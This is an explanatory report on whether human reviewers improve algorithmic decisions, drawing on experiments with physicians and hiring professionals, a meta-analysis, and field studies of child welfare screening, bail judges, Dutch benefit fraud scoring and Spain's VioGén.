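Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If leaving a wrong output in place does harm *A* and overturning a right one does harm *B*, review is worthwhile when *eHA* > (1 − *e*)*FB*. The moderate reviewer corrects 60 outputs and spoils 90, so her review is worthwhile if *A* is more than 1.5 times *B*. An agency whose reviewers see only flags might well think suspending an honest claimant is five times as bad as paying a dishonest one. It should then keep her, even though she increases the number of errors. If the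 system were wrong 1% of the time, she would correct 6 outputs and spoil 99, so *A* would have to be more than 16.5 times *B*.

If there are more than two possible answers, the condition is harder to meet because a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another.

### A classifier that stopped working

The formula doesn't give the values of *H* and *F* for real professionals. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system's recommendations. The researchers said that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited the recommendations so that nine of the first ten were right, then six of the next ten, then five, then none.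 In the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had malfunctioned.

Half of the physicians saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half first had to listen and commit to an answer, which they could change after seeing the recommendation. Psychologists call this technique cognitive forcing, and the researchers expected it to help.

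In the first block, the recommendations were right 90% of the time, but physicians using them were right only 81% of the time, so their involvement nearly doubled the errors. To score that low, they must have rejected about one in ten of the right recommendations, even if they accepted every wrong one. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong, so the physicians' accuracy of 58% was also their hit rate. They accepted the wrong recommendation in the other 42% of cases.

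The physicians could have done better alone, since in the last three blocks those who saw recommendations were more accurate than the system but less accurate than those who did not. The recordings had not become harder, because in the group that answered before seeing the recommendation, the accuracy of first answers did not fall significantly from block to block. This is good evidence of automation bias, because physicians in that group gave better answers first and then abandoned some of them after seeing the recommendation. A high acceptance rate alone would not be good evidence, because reviewers may accept a wrong output when they cannot tell that it is wrong.

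Few of the 48 physicians noticed that the system was failing. After the experiment, 6 mentioned it unprompted, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Among those who answered first, confidence in their initial answers dropped sooner than trust in the system did, even though the answers were no worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the system.

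They also propose two tests of whether oversight succeeds. The first is whether people and the system together do better than the system alone, and the second is whether they do no worse than people alone. The first block failed the first test and the other three failed the second. A hospital with an excellent tool should care most about the first test, because its doctors may be overriding good advice, while one that fears a sudden malfunction should care more about the second.

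The experiment tested one skill in a laboratory, where the physicians had no patient to examine and no vital signs to check. The system also got worse quickly and always in the same order. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) doubts that a credit officer who approves fifty outputs a day would do better than these physicians, who knew they were taking part in an experiment. That seems right for an officer who sees only a score, but one who can phone the applicant has a source of evidence that the physicians lacked.

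### Following too much and too little

*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) reviews older medical studies that found similar problems. Experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule incorrect advice in 33% to 48% of cases. Correct advice made physicians more accurate at reading electrocardiograms than they were unaided, but incorrect advice made them far less accurate.

People also reject advice they should take, which researchers call under-reliance. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), an early experiment on risk scores, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict how defendants would behave if released before trial. Their predictions were less accurate than the risk score's even when they could see the score. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview for general readers, cites this experiment as evidence that reviewers can introduce errors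 into accurate or fair outputs. It also cites Gaube and others' 2024 study of medical imaging, whose title states that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance.

The largest of these experiments concerned discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score, while a "fair" model left gender and nationality out.

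Next they recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking. Each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, with the generic model, the fair model or no model. The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic model might lead to discrimination, and paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendations, but those with a model earned no more than those without one.

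The professionals ignored much of the useful information in the recommendations, but the recommendations still influenced whom they chose. Without a model, the professionals favoured women over men. The fair model removed this preference, and the generic model, which strongly favoured men, reversed it. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce their nationality bias.

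Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias, and that they overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. The second conclusion needs care, because in the same study personal preferences influenced choices no more with a model than without one. People seem to have applied their usual preferences, which the model did not make stronger or weaker.

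Nobody had asked the participants to prevent discrimination, and they earned money only for picking good performers, so it would be harsh to call this a failure of oversight. Their jobs may put them in a similar position, however. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends that organisations give staff this guidance and show them data on their own performance and possible biases.

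The design also put the reviewers at a disadvantage, because the researchers deliberately gave the models only facts that the professionals could also see. Bainbridge's argument implies that a person who rechecks a calculation using the same inputs has little to add. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a radiology experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, varied whether radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical context. The context improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not do so consistently. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Agarwal's team concluded that unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to both.

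### What 106 experiments found

Single experiments can mislead, because a researcher can choose a task that suits people or one that suits machines. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, gathered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which counts them in standard deviations so that experiments with different scales can be compared:

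| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when people did better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI did better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with the AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The last row is the relevant one for an agency that wants to know whether reviewers improve its software's results. In those cases the AI was better than the person, and adding the person made the results worse.

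People and AI together did better than either alone where people were already better than the AI. Vaccaro's team illustrates this with experiments by Cabrera and others that used the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In recognising birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people only 55%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro's team suspects that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

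In-Mind's overview gives the example of a medical tool that is right for 90% of patients and doctors who are right for 80%. If the diagnosis is yes or no and their mistakes are independent, the doctors and the tool will disagree about 260 of every 1,000 patients. The tool will be right about 180 of these and the doctors about 80. Doctors who always follow their own judgement would raise the number of errors from 100 to 200. They can improve on the tool only if they overrule it more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

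The results also depended on the type of task. The average effect for combinations was negative (−0.27) when people chose between a fixed set of options, as they do in most output review. It was positive (+0.19) when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, but there were too few of these results to rule out chance.

Results varied widely around these averages, which also depend on the tasks researchers chose to study. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average was +0.22, again too uncertain to count as a gain. The meta-analysis therefore provides strong evidence against the usual arrangement but little evidence about others.

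A reanalysis of the same studies, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, disputes the pessimistic reading. It argues that most of the experiments gave participants no chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. Studies that told participants whether their decisions had turned out right showed somewhat better combined human–AI results than those that did not. The evidence for this difference is tentative, and studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, so the reanalysis calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

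### Explanations

An explanation lists what pushed a score up or down. The investigator might see that two changes of address added 1.0 to the claimant's total, which would direct her to the clerk's mistake. But if every entry in the file is correct, the explanation gives her no new evidence about whether the score is wrong.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals saw a plus or minus grade for every characteristic and still followed the recommendations only slightly more often than chance.

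Although the overall effect was null, the later reanalysis found that explanations were associated with gains when participants also received feedback on outcomes, and with losses when they did not. This makes sense, because a plausible explanation can make a wrong answer look right to someone who has never been able to check such explanations against the facts.

Reviewers in work like fraud investigation are hard to give feedback to. If an investigator clears a dishonest claimant, the agency usually closes the file and never learns of the mistake. If she upholds a flag against an honest person who doesn't appeal, the agency records the case as proven fraud. To give her reliable feedback, the agency would have to thoroughly investigate a random sample of both the cases she cleared and the cases she upheld.

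### Displayed uncertainty

Software can also display a confidence score with each output. Vaccaro's team found no significant effect from this either, and Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of both confidence scores and training as inconsistent. Schlicker's group still recommends uncertainty indicators, although its experiment did not include them.

Confidence scores may be more useful for choosing which outputs people review than as information to show them. Suppose that the 200 outputs the system is least sure about contain 60 of its 100 errors. If the moderate reviewer checks only those 200, she corrects 36 errors and spoils 14 right outputs, which leaves 78 errors, compared with 130 when she checked everything. She does better because 30% of the uncertain outputs are wrong, so reviewing them reduces errors as long as her hit rate is more than 2.3 times her false-alarm rate. Among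 the other 800, it would have to be more than 19 times as high.

The method fails if a broken system is confidently wrong, because nobody checks those outputs.

### Forming a view first

Experimental evidence supports having reviewers answer before they see the output. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared three kinds of cognitive forcing with two ordinary displays of explanations, and reported that forcing reduced overreliance. They had also predicted a trade-off: people would dislike the designs that made them think harder.

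The heart-sound experiment is the main evidence against making reviewers answer before they see the recommendation. When every recommendation was wrong, physicians who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the recommendation first. Neely reports that the group forced to answer first did worse, but this is uncertain because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. A rough calculation from the published figures gives the 12.5-point gap a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is safer to conclude that forcing did not help.

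People in these experiments could have erred for different reasons. Forcing makes people produce their own answer, but they still have to decide whether to keep it. A physician who thinks a machine is right 96% of the time has a good reason to defer when it disagrees with her, even if she has already written down her own answer. Forcing may therefore work better against inattention than against misplaced trust. Schlicker and colleagues mention that people who keep making their own diagnoses may also keep their skill, though working this way takes more time.

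### Warnings and training

If reviewers trust a system too much, employers could tell them that it makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that people took on less of an AI system's bias after such warnings. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also received a kind of warning, when researchers told them that relying on the generic model might lead to discrimination, but they still followed that model as much as the fair one.

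A general warning mostly changes response bias. It makes a reviewer more willing to override outputs without helping her see which ones are wrong. It will therefore help people who accept almost everything and harm people who already override too much. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were far from accepting everything, so telling them to be more sceptical would probably have lowered their earnings.

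Training could improve sensitivity if it taught people what the system's mistakes look like. For instance, an agency could show investigators past cases in which duplicated addresses led to false flags. Whether this works will depend on how often errors follow a recognisable pattern. Schlicker's group leaves dedicated oversight training to future research.

### Seeded errors

Neely proposes that organisations plant known errors among the outputs and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto luggage scans. Neely offers planted errors as a test for executives who claim to have human oversight, and cites no trial of whether they improve decisions. The last block of the heart-sound experiment was in effect a batch of ten planted errors, and the physicians caught 58%. Neely would also have organisations set thresholds at which the machine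 must pass the decision to a person.

Seeding has an advantage over ordinary feedback because the organisation already knows the right answers and can tell reviewers at once what they missed. Bainbridge's warning that artificial failures would destroy operators' trust applies less here because one fake file among a hundred real ones doesn't make the software seem broken. The organisation has to make sure no fake output takes effect. Seeding many errors could also make reviewers more suspicious than usual, which would raise both their hit rate and their false-alarm rate while it lasted.

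Neely's test measures only the hit rate, so a reviewer who rejected every output would get a perfect score. An organisation also needs to include outputs it knows to be correct and count how many its reviewers override. It needs a fair number of both kinds, because a reviewer who catches 6 of 10 seeded errors might have a true hit rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, the organisation would have to plant hundreds of correct outputs to find out whether a reviewer's false-alarm rate is low enough for the review to be useful.

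## Does a human final decision improve results in practice?

Unlike an organisation that plants errors among its outputs, courts and welfare agencies don't know the right answers in advance, and they never learn them for many of the people they decide about. Researchers have still found ways to judge whether real reviewers use their authority well. The results are more mixed than those from the laboratory. They are mostly poor for bail judges and surprisingly good for child protection workers.

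### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a pretrial tool recommends releasing 100 defendants. The judge releases 80 and detains the other 20. Of the 80, 12 miss a court date or commit a new offence. Nobody can say how many of the 20 would have done the same, because they were in jail. The judge's record would look the same whether she had detained the 20 most dangerous people in the group or 20 people who would all have come back to court.

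In the selective labels problem, a decision determines whose outcomes anyone observes. Lenders, for example, never learn whether an applicant they refused would have repaid. Judges and fraud investigators get poor feedback for the same reason. A judge may hear about a robbery by someone they released, but does not find out when a detention was needless.

Comparing how judges' released defendants behave is a poor way to measure the judges' skill, because a judge who releases only the safest half will have a good record however well she decides. Researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on the decision, or random variation in who decides a case or what information that person sees.

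### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's child welfare hotline introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe how it works:

1. Someone reports a concern about a child. The law requires an investigation of some reports, such as those of sexual abuse. For most others, a call worker decides whether to investigate.
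2. The software collects county records on everyone connected with the report, including past contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health services.
3. For each child, one model estimates the chance that the county will place the child outside the home, and another the chance of a further report. The software converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20.
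4. The worker sees only the highest score across both models and all the children.
5. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen also shows the label "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

For a time, some of the scores were wrong because faulty database queries returned zeros for certain facts, leaving parts of a family's history out of the calculation. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues used it as a natural experiment, comparing the score each worker saw with the score the tool should have displayed. This avoids the selective labels problem because the benchmark, the correct score, exists for every family, whether or not it was investigated.

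The workers used the tool but did not always follow it. After the launch, the county still investigated about 45% of all reports, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among those that belonged in the mandatory group. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about as likely to be investigated whether the score on the screen was high or very low.

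Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families with a mandatory label and 57% of those labeled by mistake, so they overrode 43% of the wrong labels and somewhat under 34% of the right ones. If no more than half of the labels were wrong, these rates imply a *d′* between about 0.2 and 0.5, well below the 1.5 of the hypothetical reviewers in the previous section. The comparison is a little unfair, since many scores were only slightly off and a family that should have scored 17 may still need a visit.

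A worker who made up her own mind from the phone call would also agree more often with the correct score than with an incorrect one. The results therefore show that workers kept some independence from the score, but not that they noticed it was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the fault if the screen had shown the facts behind the score, which suggests that the workers didn't detect it.

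The fault was also unusually easy to work around, because workers could still look up the facts the software had lost, much as an investigator can find the date of a duplicated address. The study can't show whether they would do as well when a tool has all its facts right but is still wrong about the family. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these workers had learned the job before the tool arrived. Recruits who have never worked without a score may check the records less, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

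### Race and the same hotline

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and others reported in 2022 that Allegheny's workers made the tool's decisions less racially unequal. The county then sent them corrected data, and within two days they published a reanalysis, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table shows the shares of children whom the county investigated, or would have investigated under two automatic rules. The last row is calculated from their counts of children with the mandatory label.

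| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, every high score | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory labels only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The main result, the comparison of 17.9 points with 7.1, held when the data changed. But the workers' own gap was 7.8 points before the tool existed, so it is more accurate to say that they stopped the tool from widening the gap than that they and the tool together narrowed it. The choice of automatic rule also matters. Under the rule in the third row, 58% of all children would be investigated, far more than under the workers' decisions, though the stricter rule also produces a wider gap than theirs.

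The corrected data no longer supported their finding about accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which is more accurate. One reason is that the decision to investigate helps bring about the outcomes the tool predicts, such as placement, which is a problem related to selective labels.

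A smaller gap is also not necessarily better for children. If a worker declines to investigate a report about a Black child who is in danger, the gap shrinks but the child remains in danger. To find out whether discretion protects children, researchers need to know what happened to them afterwards, including those the county never visited.

### A trial that used hospital records

In *Better Together?* (2025, revised February 2026), Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in another county, covering 4,681 reported families, and linked the results to hospital data from across Colorado. A hospital records a child's broken arm whether or not a social worker has ever visited the home, so the decision to investigate does not determine whose injuries the researchers can see.

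In this county, teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning to review the latest reports. They investigate roughly 30% of them. For a random set of families, the team could open a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. Looking at the score was optional, and a high score didn't trigger any automatic action. The teams consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

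Children in the families with an available score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. The teams had shifted their investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm, often without following the score. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, and the teams didn't investigate more of the children with high scores.

Grimon and Mills analysed the notes from the teams' discussions to find out how this happened. When the teams had the score, they talked more about facts the formula lacked, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed. The score seems to have saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history. The gains were greatest in complicated cases.

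The formula estimated how much risk a child faced, whereas the teams had to decide where a visit would help. A family that already sees a caseworker every week may score 19 and gain little from another investigation, while a family that scores 6 may need one urgently because a violent man has just moved in.

The findings on race are partly the opposite of those from Allegheny. Workers who couldn't see the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, but the rates were similar when workers could see it, with no detectable rise in harm. The tool seems to have limited the effect of the workers' bias, although only 4% of the children in the trial were Black.

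This trial is the best field evidence that reviewers can use a score well, but it only directly compares workers who had the tool with workers who did not. The law and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how that group would have done. They conclude that workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone. The trial is part of a research programme that the tool's developer helps lead, though Grimon and Mills publicly registered their design in advance.

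### Sixty-two bail judges

The results for American bail judges are much less encouraging. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. In each case, the judge received a recommendation to release or detain, along with scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

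To judge these overrides, the researchers had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved. They used the fact that the court's rota assigned defendants to judges more or less at random within each shift. The method works roughly like this:

1. Take all the defendants below some risk score. Say one judge releases 80% of them, and 12% of those she releases miss court or face a new arrest. Another releases 90%, with a rate of 14%.
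2. Since chance decided who went to which judge, both had similar defendants. The second judge's higher rate must come from the extra people she released.
3. Extend the line. If releasing another 10% adds two points, releasing everyone below that score would give a rate of about 16%. That is the estimate for an algorithm that released them all.
4. Repeat this for many cut-offs, then compare each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants as she does.

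The last step separates a judge's skill from her leniency, because a judge who releases more people will see more of them arrested even if she ranks their risks perfectly. The third step is the most open to doubt because it extends a trend beyond most of the data, but the results were similar when the researchers extended the trend in other ways.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, but most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them.

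The better judges had no more experience than the rest. They also overrode the algorithm about as often and for apparently similar defendants, so counting overrides would not have identified them. They differed in how they used facts outside the formula. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the less skilled judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. Court records show that the less skilled judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After another defendant committed a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people.

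This court was close to the worst case for output review. Judges usually decided from the report before the hearing. The hearing lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything, so they had almost no chance to discover the kind of fact an investigator might learn from a phone call.

They also had only one lawful aim, to release most people while limiting missed court dates and new offences, so it is fair to compare them with an algorithm that predicts those outcomes. Sentencing is different. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examined what happened when judges received risk scores for sentencing. The judges responded to the scores but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, and the researchers found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. They read the pattern as a sign that judges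 had other aims. A judge might show mercy to a nineteen-year-old although youth raises the risk of reoffending. An accuracy test would count that as a mistake even if she knew the risk and accepted it. A 2019 version of the paper also reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Kosuke Imai and others ran what they believe was the first randomised trial of risk scores with a real judge (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). In Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomised whether the judge at a first hearing received the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores with a recommendation. The judge then either required cash bail or released the defendant on a signature. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these cases, about 40% of the total, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*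 (2024).

Randomisation gets around the missing outcomes. Suppose a judge sees the score in 1,000 randomly chosen cases and not in another 1,000. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released on a signature, though no one knows that number. If 600 people in the first group were released this way and behaved well, compared with 620 in the second, the judge demanded bail unnecessarily from about 20 more people in the first group. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference in unnecessary bail demands without knowing the error rate in either group.

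The score made no significant difference to the judge's errors, but it had a small effect on the decisions. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 76% when the judge had. Roughly a quarter of defendants had to post cash bail either way.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the tool would have done alone. They could only calculate a range, because when the judge imposed bail on someone the tool would have released, nobody could observe what that person would have done if released. Even so, the tool alone would clearly have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did. For violent crime, they preferred the judge's decisions even when they counted unnecessary bail as only 0.35 times as bad as a missed offence.

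The algorithm did better than most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, but the judge did better than the tool in Dane County. Much of this contradiction probably comes from how the studies made the comparison. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people, so they tested only who could rank defendants better. The Dane County analysis used the tool's own cut-off, which would have required cash bail from about 36% of defendants. Only 5% of defendants in the data went on to a new violent offence. If that is near the true rate, a rule that requires bail from 36% is wrong in at least 31% of cases, and one that requires it from 25% is wrong in at least 20%, however well it ranks defendants. The judge's advantage may therefore come mostly from being more lenient than a harsh cut-off. That is still useful, but a county could get the same benefit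 by changing the cut-off.

The trial is also limited because it evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out. In a city where one judge in ten beats the algorithm, one judge's results are weak evidence of how the others would perform. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research on criminal courts and concluded that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

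### When disagreement is costly

A judge may follow a recommendation because she finds it convincing or because it protects her from blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) partly separates these motives. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could already see each defendant's risk level, and the state did not change how it calculated risk. High-risk cases, which got no such recommendation, served as a comparison.

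Decisions without money bail became about 50% more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of that increase may have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the new policy required them to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases, and concluded that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for people near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, even though judges almost certainly already knew that these people were low risk.

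Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lets a judge share the blame if someone she releases on the state's advice commits a crime. The data fit this, though judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the legislature wanted. Since the study measures decisions and not later offences, it avoids the selective labels problem but can't show whether the decisions improved. In an earlier draft, Albright (2023) found that some judges followed the recommendations more than others, and that this widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

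A visible mistake hurts a judge more near an election. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that just before a contested re-election, judges became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual habits soon after the vote. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Public scrutiny changed how readily judges detained defendants, but not how well they distinguished those who would commit misconduct from those who would not (in signal detection terms, their response bias but not their sensitivity).

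### High-risk files without reasons

Reviewers in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had authority but very little information. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model that gave benefit applications a risk score, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the officials received no information about why an application had scored high.

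An official in that position lacks what Sterz and her co-authors call epistemic access. She has to search the whole file, and many honest people's files lack a signature or include a sum that doesn't quite add up, which will seem to confirm the score. If foreign nationality had raised the score, she couldn't tell from anything in front of her.

The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded large repayments from them, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model and its reviewers were only part of the cause. The authority read the law so strictly that parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit. It also investigated whole groups of parents for fraud. A better-informed reviewer might have cleared more families at the start, but could not have reduced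 the penalty for those who had made a minor error. Amnesty's account shows what the reviewers lacked but does not measure how often they recognised an honest applicant.

### What a 95% acceptance rate means

Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to help police protect women from violent partners and former partners. After a woman reports violence, an officer fills in a questionnaire about the incident, the man and her circumstances. The software computes a risk level, which determines the minimum protection she receives. Officers could raise the computed level but not lower it. The Eticas Foundation reported in a 2022 external audit that officers kept the computed level in about 95% of cases.

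This figure can't establish that officers rubber-stamp the result, although critics often cite it as proof and may be right. Officers can influence the computed level through the form they fill in beforehand. An officer who thinks a man is dangerous can record his threats as serious. The level will then already reflect her view, and she'll have no reason to change it. The override rate counts only disagreement that remains after the form is complete. It also omits every case in which officers thought the level was too high, because they could not lower it.

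More generally, the 95% acceptance rate in Spain is hard to interpret without knowing how often officers would have chosen the same level on their own. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the tool in about 76% of cases after seeing its advice and in 70% without seeing it, so the advice accounted for only about six percentage points. To get a similar baseline for Spain, researchers would need a random set of cases in which officers choose a level before the software displays one. If officers matched the software 93% of the time unaided, the 95% would show almost no deference. If they matched it 60% of the time, the software would be changing the outcome in at least a third of all cases.

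Even that would measure only the officers' influence, not whether they raise the right cases. Testing that means comparing the risk levels with what happened afterwards, which police protection can change. Suppose an officer raises a woman's risk level, she receives daily patrols, and the man stays away. The officer may have prevented an attack or seen a danger that wasn't there, and the record would be the same either way. The outcome can be observed here, unlike what a detained defendant would have done if released, but the officer's decision may have changed it.

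### What the better reviewers had

These settings differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate a cause. Comparisons within a setting are a better guide, and they suggest that extra information helps only if it is relevant to the decision. All 62 bail judges received the same kind of report, which included facts the formula did not use, and most made worse decisions than the formula. For the child protection teams, the formula summarised a family's past and the caller described what was happening now, so the new information was usually relevant.

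The child protection teams also had only minutes for each family, so time per case explains less than one might expect. But team members shared the work, with one looking up records while another took notes, and they had to discuss the case before deciding. Grimon and Mills found that the tool reduced disparities more in larger teams. Teams of different sizes may have differed in other ways, but the result fits Banks's view that expertise arises between colleagues.

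Workload also affects the consequences of a mistake for the person who makes it. Allegheny investigated about the same share of reports before and after it introduced the tool, which De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to limited resources. A worker there who sends an investigator to the wrong family uses up a visit that another child needed. A bail judge who detains one more person gives up nothing of her own and protects herself from bad publicity.

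Making overrides somewhat harder may be useful. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline a family with a mandatory label, and they still declined about a third of these families. A supervisor can read the same file and ask for a reason, which should discourage careless overrides more than well-founded ones. By contrast, a judge who fears bad press has reason to avoid all lenient overrides, including well-founded ones.

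## What reviewing outputs one at a time leaves out

Bail judges and child protection workers decide about one defendant or one family at a time. An agency could employ excellent reviewers and still run a bad system, because some faults appear only across many outputs.

### A disparity that one reviewer cannot see

Suppose fraud software wrongly flags 10% of the honest claimants in group A and 20% of those in group B. A reviewer whose caseload includes 20 honest claimants from each group can expect 2 wrong flags in group A and 4 in group B. That gap is weak evidence of a difference between the groups, because if the software wrongly flagged 15% of both, chance alone would produce a gap of at least two about half the time. Even with rates of 10% and 20%, about one reviewer in four would see no gap or a gap in the opposite direction.

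An analyst with records of 10,000 honest claimants from each group would find about 1,000 wrong flags in group A and 2,000 in group B. If the software treated the groups equally, chance would almost never produce a gap larger than about 150.

A reviewer who reads only flagged files can't calculate the rate of wrongful flags, because she doesn't know how many honest people the software didn't flag. If the software wrongly flags 90 of 900 honest claimants in group A and 20 of 100 in group B, group A will seem to her to be worse affected, even though honest claimants in group B are twice as likely to be flagged.

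Careful and even-handed review does not remove the disparity either. If reviewers clear 60% of the wrong flags in both groups, 400 of the 1,000 in group A and 800 of the 2,000 in group B remain. The reviewers have spared 1,800 people, but an honest member of group B is still twice as likely to lose her benefits.

Someone therefore has to count the errors for each group. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, point out that this is possible with tools built for a single task, because analysts can break down the tools' error rates by ethnicity, age or gender. In the example, an analyst with records of about 200 honest claimants from each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

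### The wrong target or the wrong threshold

A model's target is whatever its developers train it to predict. A benefit agency may want to predict fraud, but its records show only the fraud that investigators have proved. Suppose two districts each had 1,000 claims last year, 100 of them false. Investigators checked half the northern claims and a tenth of the southern ones, so they found 50 false claims in the north and 10 in the south. If the agency counts every unchecked claim as honest, the model will learn that northern claims are five times as likely to be false, although the true rates are the same.

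Reviewers will then receive many more northern files. They can clear each honest northerner, but they have no reason to suspect the model, because every file they see is accurate and they never see the southern files they should have received. If the agency retrains the model on the cases they prove, the imbalance will probably grow, much as a video feed narrows when it learns from clicks on its own recommendations.

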